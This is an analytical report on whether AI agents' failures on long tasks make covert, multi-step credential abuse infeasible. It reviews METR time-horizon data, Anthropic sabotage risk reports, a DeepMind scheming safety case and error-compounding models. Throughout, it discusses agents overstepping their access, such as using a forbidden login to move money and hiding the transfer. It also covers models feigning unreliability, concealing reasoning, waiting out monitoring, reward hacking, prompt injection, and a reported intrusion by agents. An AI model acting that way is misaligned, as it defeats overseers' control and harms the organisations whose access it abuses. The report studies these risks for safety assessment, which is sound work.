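# Long-task unreliability in AI agents and the feasibility of multi-step credential abuse

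## What is the argument that agents are too unreliable to misuse their access?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model picks an action, such as running a command or querying a database, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. This can continue for many steps. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act towards complex goals with limited human supervision. It proposes studying agents that do office work such as managing calendars and drafting policy documents, analyse security data, and build and release software. Agents need credentials for all of this work because it requires access to other systems.

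A credential is a password, key or access token that lets its holder use a system. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by two NIST staff members, describes how people give credentials to agents. Employees share their own logins, and developers supply long-lived API keys (strings that let one program call another), often because that is the fastest way to get a trial running. These keys don't prove who is using them, and they tend to give access to a whole service when the task needs only part of it. Others run the agent on an employee's computer under the employee's own account, where it can do whatever the employee can and its actions look like the employee's. Narrower access is hard to arrange in advance. Among other questions, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to limit an agent to the privileges it needs when nobody can fully predict what its task will require.

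Multi-step credential abuse means using access for a purpose its owner did not approve, through several steps that depend on one another. Generally, the agent finds an opportunity, gains or extends access, acts, and stays unnoticed for as long as the purpose requires. Suppose a company assigns an agent to match invoices with payments. The agent finds a payment system login outside its assignment, uses it to move money, and hides the transfer from the accounts staff. If the company had given the agent payment rights from the start, the abuse would take one fewer step.

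The definition excludes accidents, such as an agent wiping a dataset by mistake. It does not require a lasting hostile goal, so it includes an agent that uses a forbidden login only to finish its assigned job, because that agent has still gone beyond what the owner authorized.

### The four premises

Could an agent that often botches long assignments carry out such a chain? The argument that it could not is, as applied to credentials, a reconstruction; the nearest published versions concern sabotage of AI developers and other organisations. It runs:

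1. Agents often fail assigned tasks that would take a skilled person hours.
2. Covert misuse of access is at least as long and as hard as those tasks.
3. The rate at which agents fail assigned work carries over to misuse.
4. So an attempt at covert misuse would fail, or someone would catch it.

The argument starts from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a March 2025 paper in which the evaluation organisation METR noted that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any single step. If that is right, a misuse of access that takes many steps could be beyond agents even if each step is easy. The observation described the models of early 2025, and judging how much of it still holds requires later measurements of time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success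 rate) and studies of how errors accumulate from step to step.

The view that covert misuse is harder than ordinary work rests more on intuition than on measurement. Misuse seems to involve an ordinary job, such as finding a way around an unfamiliar system and completing a transaction in it, with the added need for secrecy. But an agent that already holds a broad credential might need only a handful of actions, whereas an hours-long benchmark task usually requires a finished piece of work. Evidence on their relative difficulty comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks, and from experiments in which a model must complete a hidden task alongside an open one.

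Benchmark failure rates may not carry over to misuse, because the two kinds of work differ in more than length. A benchmark scores an agent against a specification that somebody else wrote, while a misuser can abandon a difficult target for an easier one and may profit from a half-finished job. But developers train agents intensively for assigned work and train them to refuse attacks, so an agent could well do worse at misuse than its benchmark scores suggest. Comparisons between scores on assigned work and results in simulated attacks provide evidence on whether the rates carry over.

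The last line also contains an assumption of its own: that a failed attempt leaves traces and that somebody reads them. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Let each attempt succeed with probability p, let a failed attempt come to light with probability d, and let all attempts stop once anybody notices one. If attempts are independent and otherwise continue, the chance that one succeeds before any comes to light is

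p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If an agent succeeds on 1% of attempts and keeps trying until a failure is noticed, its chance of succeeding first is about 2% when half of its failures are noticed and about 50% when only 1% are. A low success rate is therefore weak protection when few failures are noticed, and there is reason to doubt that people would notice them. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies have warned in guidance that compromised agents with excessive permissions could approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in audit logs. The most direct evidence here is the record of real intrusions in 2025 and 2026, including the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

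### Who has made the argument

Anthropic (2025) stated this argument most clearly in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4 might autonomously take actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report claimed that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous action. The everyday errors Anthropic listed included trying to receive payments at account numbers the model had made up. Anthropic also claimed that on complex tasks the model could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when testers prompted it to. It inferred from these two claims that if Opus 4 attempted sabotage of that difficulty, the model would fail visibly often enough for staff to notice the tendency.

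Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 was feigning unreliability. It had trained the model hard for reliable performance, and a model that seems unreliable gets narrower use and less access, which would defeat most schemes. Opus 4 also fit a gradual trend across models, so deception would require a sudden jump from genuine unreliability to high reliability, plus the ability and inclination to hide it.

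Anthropic was more cautious about its tests of concealment. It was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability, and found it plausible that better prompting would noticeably improve the results. METR (2025), which reviewed the assessment from outside, wrote that Anthropic's claim about concealment was imprecise about which tasks it covered and did not apply to "simple" reasoning about misaligned goals or about being under evaluation. METR therefore thought that some of Anthropic's conclusions, including those on the reliability of monitoring, might be overconfident. This matters for credentials because deciding to use a readily available login may take very little reasoning.

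Anthropic has kept a version of the argument since then, but has given it less weight each time. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, still held that limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning made ambitious harmful actions very difficult, given the security and monitoring in place. But it now described the model as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview changed "hours" to "hours or days". Anthropic estimated separately whether the model would attempt harm and whether an attempt would succeed despite the company's safeguards, and said it could not rely on the model's limited access alone to rule out any of the pathways to harm it studied. It put the overall risk at "very low, but higher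 than for previous models". By August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is, the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". These ratings also reflect judgements about the models' goals and the quality of monitoring, so the increase doesn't directly measure how much less protection unreliability now provides.

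### Unprompted and directed misuse

All of Anthropic's assessments described above concern a model acting autonomously, and the company excludes harm in which people's deliberate actions play a central part. An agent acts unprompted when it does something outside its assignment that no human asked for, and it acts as a directed agent when a human attacker supplies the purpose. The four premises fit the unprompted case much better than the directed one.

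An agent that misuses its access unprompted has to find the opportunity and recover from its own mistakes. It usually works inside the organisation it would be harming, where one obvious failure may lead staff to withdraw its access. An attacker who directs an agent can choose the target, notice when the agent has gone wrong, restart it, and do the hardest stage by hand. The attacker may lose little more than time when a run fails. The agent's success rate over a whole task understates what the two can do together, because the attacker breaks the long task into shorter ones.

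Prompt injection belongs with directed misuse, although it looks like a mixture. An outsider plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them with credentials that its legitimate owner supplied. The attacker has a purpose but often has little chance to correct the agent midway, so unreliability may protect more here than it does against an attacker who runs the agent personally. But another kind of unreliability makes the attack possible, and Anthropic counted susceptibility to prompt injection among the signs of Opus 4's limits.

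### Loud and covert misuse

The argument concerns covert misuse, which works only if nobody notices for some time, and much of the argument's force comes from the difficulty of staying hidden. Loud misuse, such as stealing money or taking down a system, does its harm before detection can help, even though everyone may know within the hour. Without the need to hide, the task may take only one or two actions, so the failure rate on hours-long work is weak evidence about whether an agent would succeed. Anthropic acknowledged this limit for Opus 4, writing that the evidence gave strong reassurance about harm that needs extended, reliable execution and evasion of detection, but less reassurance about harm from one-off actions.

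Google DeepMind made a related argument in its published safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro (a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Its researchers argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Six outside reviewers objected in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that severe harm can follow from a single change that passes ordinary oversight. They gave two examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital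 sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, so they show how much damage one privileged action can do but not whether an agent would take one deliberately. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike case is still enough to support the objection. Access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary controls made the damage possible, and a broad enough credential can give an agent that access. Human approval is the usual control on single consequential actions, but NIST staff warn that people who face constant permission requests learn to click "allow" by reflex.

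### What depends on the argument

If the argument holds, the near-term risk of covert, multi-step abuse is lower than agents' broad access would suggest. An agent's good behaviour is also harder to interpret, because it may be due to inability as much as restraint, and a more capable successor might behave differently with the same credentials.

Inability alone, though, would not explain a clean record, because an agent that was inclined to misuse its access but bad at it should leave failed attempts behind. Anthropic relied on this when it expected Opus 4 to fail visibly. If monitoring is good and finds no failed attempts, the more likely explanation is that the agent is not trying. The exception is an agent that expects to be caught and therefore waits. Anthropic considered whether Opus 4.6, if misaligned, might decide that it could not risk detection and so do nothing, or do only things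 that would go unnoticed for many months. Good behaviour in high-stakes work would then be insufficient evidence of alignment. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that models at or below the frontier of the time would adopt such a strategy without earlier, clumsier failures revealing it.

If the argument fails, agents' poor performance on long tasks does not show that the risk of misuse is low, and the case for safety would have to rest on narrow credentials, monitoring and the agent's own dispositions. Inability would also no longer explain good behaviour. A clean record would then be stronger evidence of restraint, provided that the agent had real opportunities for misuse and that monitoring would have detected it.

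## How long a task can current agents complete?

Most of the evidence for the first premise, that agents often fail hours-long tasks, comes from METR's time horizons. The latest horizons on METR's tests are days long. But OpenAI and Google have published success rates for the work their own staff give to agents, and those rates imply much shorter horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, which it enlarged from 170 to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026). Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. David Rein, a METR researcher who worked on the original paper, gave examples in a September 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. One of the shortest tasks is to pick, from a few file names, the file most likely to hold a password,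 which takes a person seconds. A medium-length task is to write a script of 20 or 30 lines that processes a small data file, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. The hardest tasks at the time took people six to ten hours. One was to repair a neural network whose internal representations of words had been scrambled in an unknown way.

METR then times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. About four people typically try each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result.

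Next, METR connects a model to software that gives it tools, tunes the setup on a small practice set, and runs the agent six times on each test task, with limits on time and on how much text it can process. Each run counts as a success or a failure.

The last step is to fit a curve. Let t be the human time for a task and p the probability that a particular agent completes it. METR's standard method assumes that

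ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α measures the agent's ability, and β measures how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. METR estimates α and β from the agent's runs and uses the resulting curve to find the horizons. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are 4 to 1.

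If each doubling of task length halves an agent's odds of success, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours, because two doublings reduce the odds from 4 to 1 to even. The same agent would complete about 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

Two numbers determine the whole curve, so METR does not measure the 80% horizon independently of the 50% one. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that improvement on very hard tasks can therefore lower an agent's 80% horizon by flattening the curve.

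### What a time horizon is not

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. The stages of multi-step credential abuse depend on one another in the same way.

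An agent with a 50% horizon may consistently succeed at some tasks of that length and consistently fail at others. METR tested GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. With METR's split, and assuming that the mixed tasks succeed half the time, the figure is about 66%. Retrying one target is therefore less likely to work than a 50% horizon might suggest, although an agent that can move between targets would soon find one within its ability.

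METR's time horizon is based on how long a task would take a new hire or freelancer with little context, so an employee who already knew the project might finish a two-hour task in much less time. A horizon curve alone also cannot show where in a task an agent tends to fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, argues that finding this out requires repeated runs of the same task.

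### From seconds to a working week

Timothy B. Lee (2026) summarised the history of METR's chart in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a 50% horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that an agent fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest in the set. Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

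METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its current tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that, on the chart, Mythos Preview could complete four-hour tasks with 80% success. Rein had said that the length of tasks agents could complete doubled every seven months over the five or six years to 2025. By 2026 the usual estimate was about every four months.

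On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a new set of measurements that adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the earlier set. Citing The Information, Hamza Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

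These figures are second-hand and rounded, but a different method gives a similar estimate. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours used an Anthropic index of model capability to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If the working week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures are, and the 50% horizon is still about four times the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would be around ten hours.

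Models did much worse on METR's tests of work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

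A likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when software can check an answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. METR had already begun to test such work before the November update. Its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

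An agent misusing credentials learns straight away whether a login works or a payment has gone through, but it gets little feedback on whether anyone has become suspicious.

### Disputes over the measurement

Human completion times are least well measured for the longest tasks in METR's set. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set. Only five have measured lengths, and METR estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that human times were missing or invalid for 29% of tasks across the whole set.

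A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such gaps matter. METR treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler let it vary, to reflect failed attempts, small numbers of people and guessed values. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable:

- Confidence intervals became 14% wider.
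- Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, since a failure suggests that a task is longer than the successful times imply.
- If METR's timings were systematically off by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

A shift of that size would turn a 40-hour horizon into 17 or 92 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would have understated recent growth.

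Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve in place of the straight line, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Outside that range the line fits fairly well. So growth from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. They did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

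Horizon estimates also depend more on statistical choices as agents fail fewer of the test tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. Forecasts are even less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth models to the January data and finds that they match the past about equally well but disagree strongly about the future.

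Horizons also depend on how METR scores cheating. Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program to pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR flags suspicious runs with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide which runs to re-score. If an agent passes half of its 16-hour tasks but reviewers find that it cheated on a fifth of those passes, its true success rate is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If re-scoring lowers its odds by the same proportion at every task length, and its odds halve each time task length doubles, its 50% horizon falls from 16 hours to about 11. Counting these runs as failures makes sense for a measure of assigned work. For misuse, the lower figure could mislead, because an agent that cheats has shown it can get around a control.

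Other critics object that the tests are too unlike real work. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is small and biased and that many tasks are extremely unrealistic. He cites differences that METR itself lists, including automatic scoring, the absence of other agents to work with or against, and the lack of a penalty for mistakes in nearly all tasks. In real misuse, mistakes would often have consequences. METR rates its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and the average score is only 3.2. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

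Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a chart based on it does not show how reliable agents are. METR does publish 80% horizons, but measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short. Marcus's objection is a good one for an employer who needs work done correctly every time, but it has less force for misuse, where one success in two attempts could be enough.

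### Success rates inside AI companies

Company data avoid some of these problems because the tasks are real. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success varied even more with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's post, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories covering August to October, and the other rows are narrower types of task.

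| Kind of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

In October, agents scored 11 percentage points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones. They scored 54 points higher on monitoring training runs than on writing the software that runs finished models. Task length may explain some of that gap, since monitoring a run is probably a shorter job, but an agent's record in one kind of work is a poor guide to its record in another.

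Naam used the figures from OpenAI, along with similar data that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini Argon model, to estimate 80% horizons on real work of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He compared these with METR's chart using a rule of thumb that links METR's horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. By that rule, the chart would imply 80% horizons 33 times longer than his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times longer than his estimate for Google. Naam concludes that the chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of the chart would predict.

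Agents complete nearly half of tasks lasting a few hours but reach 80% success only on tasks of a quarter of an hour. A rough calculation shows how both can be true. It places OpenAI's two time bands at their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draws the type of curve METR uses through the two success rates.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
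| October 2026 | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes adjustments and this one doesn't. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly moved, because agents' odds of success improved more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve. METR had warned that its method could produce this effect. Some of the slow growth that Naam reports could have the same cause, in which case it is weak evidence of how agents' work on short tasks has changed. Small differences between short horizons may not mean much either, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. If OpenAI's and Google's tasks behave like METR's, the difference between 9 and 16 minutes is slight.

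Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task. METR counts the hours a newcomer would need, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume their own experienced staff, that alone could account for a tenfold difference, leaving a gap of three or four times unexplained.

Some of what remains may come from the tasks that staff choose to delegate. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests, and sometimes the agents' tools break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for both, and says his overall conclusions don't depend much on the size of the correction. A harder problem is that, as OpenAI cautions, staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' progress if staff now delegate harder work, and the rates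 overstate how well agents would do on research work in general if staff hold back tasks they expect agents to fail at. The published figures cannot separate these effects, and Google's cover only one period.

### What the first premise can still claim

The claim that agents often fail tasks of several hours still holds for real research. At OpenAI in October 2026, agents failed more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly two thirds of four-to-eight-hour ones. The claim also holds for work that depends on judgement, such as designing evaluations, where METR's staff found none of the agents' designs useful. It is out of date for self-contained software tasks with a clear test of success, where it could be defended only for tasks that take days.

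Credential abuse could fall into any of these groups. A long campaign inside an unfamiliar organisation probably resembles messy real work, where the premise still offers some reassurance. Misusing a login that an agent already holds might take a person ten minutes, and the premise has never applied to tasks that short. Even on Naam's pessimistic figures, OpenAI's agents complete about 80% of 15-minute tasks.

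The reassurance is also weakening. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures, the 50% horizon on real work doubled about every five months in 2026, not much slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tests.

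## Why do agents fail on long tasks, and do their errors compound?

An early mistake in a long task can spoil every later step that depends on it, so an agent may fail the task even when it can do each part. If errors compound steeply, each extra step makes covert misuse much less likely to succeed, but extra steps are much less of a safeguard if agents notice and repair their mistakes.

### The arithmetic of dependent steps

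Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task. If errors at different steps are independent, the agent's chance of success is

pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
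| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Small differences in per-step reliability have little effect over five steps but a very large one over a hundred. Per-step reliability therefore matters much more for a long campaign than for misusing a login the agent already has.

It is hard to say what counts as one step, because a step could be a single command or a whole subtask. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got round this by measuring tasks in human working time. Cut a task that takes a person t hours into short pieces of length Δ, and let the agent fail in each piece with probability λΔ. There are t/Δ pieces, so the chance of success is (1 − λΔ)^(t/Δ). As the pieces shrink, this approaches

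S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), where h = ln 2 / λ

λ is the hazard rate, the chance per hour of task time that an agent still on course goes wrong. This is called the constant-hazard model because λ stays the same throughout the task. The half-life h is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by working a second day.

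Under this model, if an agent's 50% horizon is h, the longest task it completes with probability q is h × ln q / ln 0.5. Its 80% horizon is therefore 0.32h, and its 99% horizon is about one seventieth of h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, although his had one adjustable number and METR's had two. The best agent in that data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise. He inferred that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to go right, and that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He did not run a formal statistical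 comparison, and he cautioned that the model might not hold for other kinds of task.

### How the half-life model has fared

METR's fitted curves provide one test. They imply that an agent's odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^s, where h is the 50% horizon and s measures how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is then h × 4^(−1/s), so it is 0.32 of the 50% horizon only if s is about 1.22. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) estimated s for 20 models in METR's January 2026 data and found only one value above 1. For the other 19 models, the 80% horizon is therefore at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In METR's older data, 15 of 32 models had values above 1, but even GPT-5's value of 1.11 gives a share of only 0.29.

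Those gaps are modest, and METR's horizons are sensitive to statistical choices. OpenAI's success rates on its own research work depart much further from the model. On a rough curve through its October 2026 figures, the 80% horizon is 0.12 times the 50% horizon.

The same figures allow a test of the constant-hazard model without fitting a curve. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard, they should have completed 0.46², or 21%, of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. In March they completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with the 5% the model predicts for the longer ones. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to delegate, so the two groups may differ in more than length. Still, doubling the length reduced the success rate much less than independent errors would.

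In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis. He had seen an analysis by Fergus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = e^(−(t/c)^κ)

The constant c sets the scale, and κ determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. According to Zhao, Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Under this curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/κ) times the 50% horizon, which is 15% to 28% of the 50% horizon for Hamilton's model estimates.

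### Falling hazard, or a mix of easy and hard tasks?

A falling hazard could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, perhaps because it has learned more about the task. It could also come from averaging over tasks of different difficulty, which produces the same pattern even if the hazard within every task is constant, as Ord's 2025 paper had already noted in a footnote.

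In an invented example, half of an agent's tasks are hard for their length, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The last column gives the prediction for a single half-life of three hours, which matches the mixture at its 50% horizon.

| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks | One half-life of 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 63% | 97% | 80% | 86% |
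| 3 hours | 13% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 hours | 2% | 77% | 39% | 25% |

The 80% horizon of the mixture is 40 minutes, only 0.22 of its 50% horizon, because hard tasks lower the success rate on short work. Doubling the length from three hours to six lowers the success rate by only 11 percentage points, because nearly all the successes at three hours come from easy tasks, and the agent can do many of those at six hours too. The example shows both departures from the half-life model even though none of its tasks has a falling hazard.

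Zhao proved that this is possible for any curve of METR's type with s of 1 or less, which includes the curves for 19 of the 20 January models, so these curves can't settle the question. There is separate evidence that tasks vary a great deal in difficulty for the same agent. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

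Repeated runs can also help to separate the explanations. If the hazard is constant within a task, succeeding twice at the task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long, since both square the chance of success. The equally hard task is less than twice as long if the hazard rises during a task, and more than twice as long if it falls.

Across the 20 January models, Zhao's median estimate was that succeeding on two tasks of the same length was about as hard as succeeding on one task 1.6 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. None of Zhao's main analyses gave a confidence interval entirely on the side of a falling hazard. But the evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than the evidence against a falling one. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten most capable models had a confidence interval that excluded a constant hazard. METR had timed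 people on few of its longest tasks, so the larger data set relies on guessed times for the tasks where the hazard matters most.

The result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data, including that repeated runs of a task are independent. It comes from a single-author preprint, whose author disclosed that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting. Even if the estimate is right, a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time it takes a person, which would produce the same pattern as a hazard that rises from one hour to the next.

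Because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, the average success rate at a given length is a poor guide to how an agent will do on a particular chain of credential abuse. An agent could get much further than the average suggests on a chain that suits it, and fail early on a shorter one that doesn't. Longer chains are still less likely to succeed, but length protects less than pⁿ predicts.

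### Experiments that lengthen the task

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran one of the largest controlled tests. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four ranges of human working time. Ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tried each task three times in each of two set-ups, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. In the plain set-up, where the model simply alternates between reasoning and using tools, the average success rates were:

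| Human working time | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

Most of the results reported by Khanal and colleagues don't support their conclusion that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. They treated the second range of task lengths as about twice as long as the first and the third as about four times as long. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so its predicted rate in the third range was 0.758⁴, or 33%, but it completed only 22%. However, eight of the ten models did at least slightly better than predicted in that range. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 85% against a prediction of 74%. If the longest range counts as eight times the shortest, all ten models beat the prediction there. The faster decline appears mainly in the mid-performing models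 between the first and second ranges.

The kind of work mattered more than how long it would take a person. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for finished subtasks. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. This supports the idea that errors accumulate with the number of dependent actions, of which human time is a rough measure.

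Compounding is easier to measure on simpler, artificial tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of task where the exact number of steps was known and software could check every answer. In one, the agent tracked account balances through a series of operations. In another, it applied a series of edits to a short text. Mittal compared three shapes of decline across 10,664 runs. The geometric curve pⁿ fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply.

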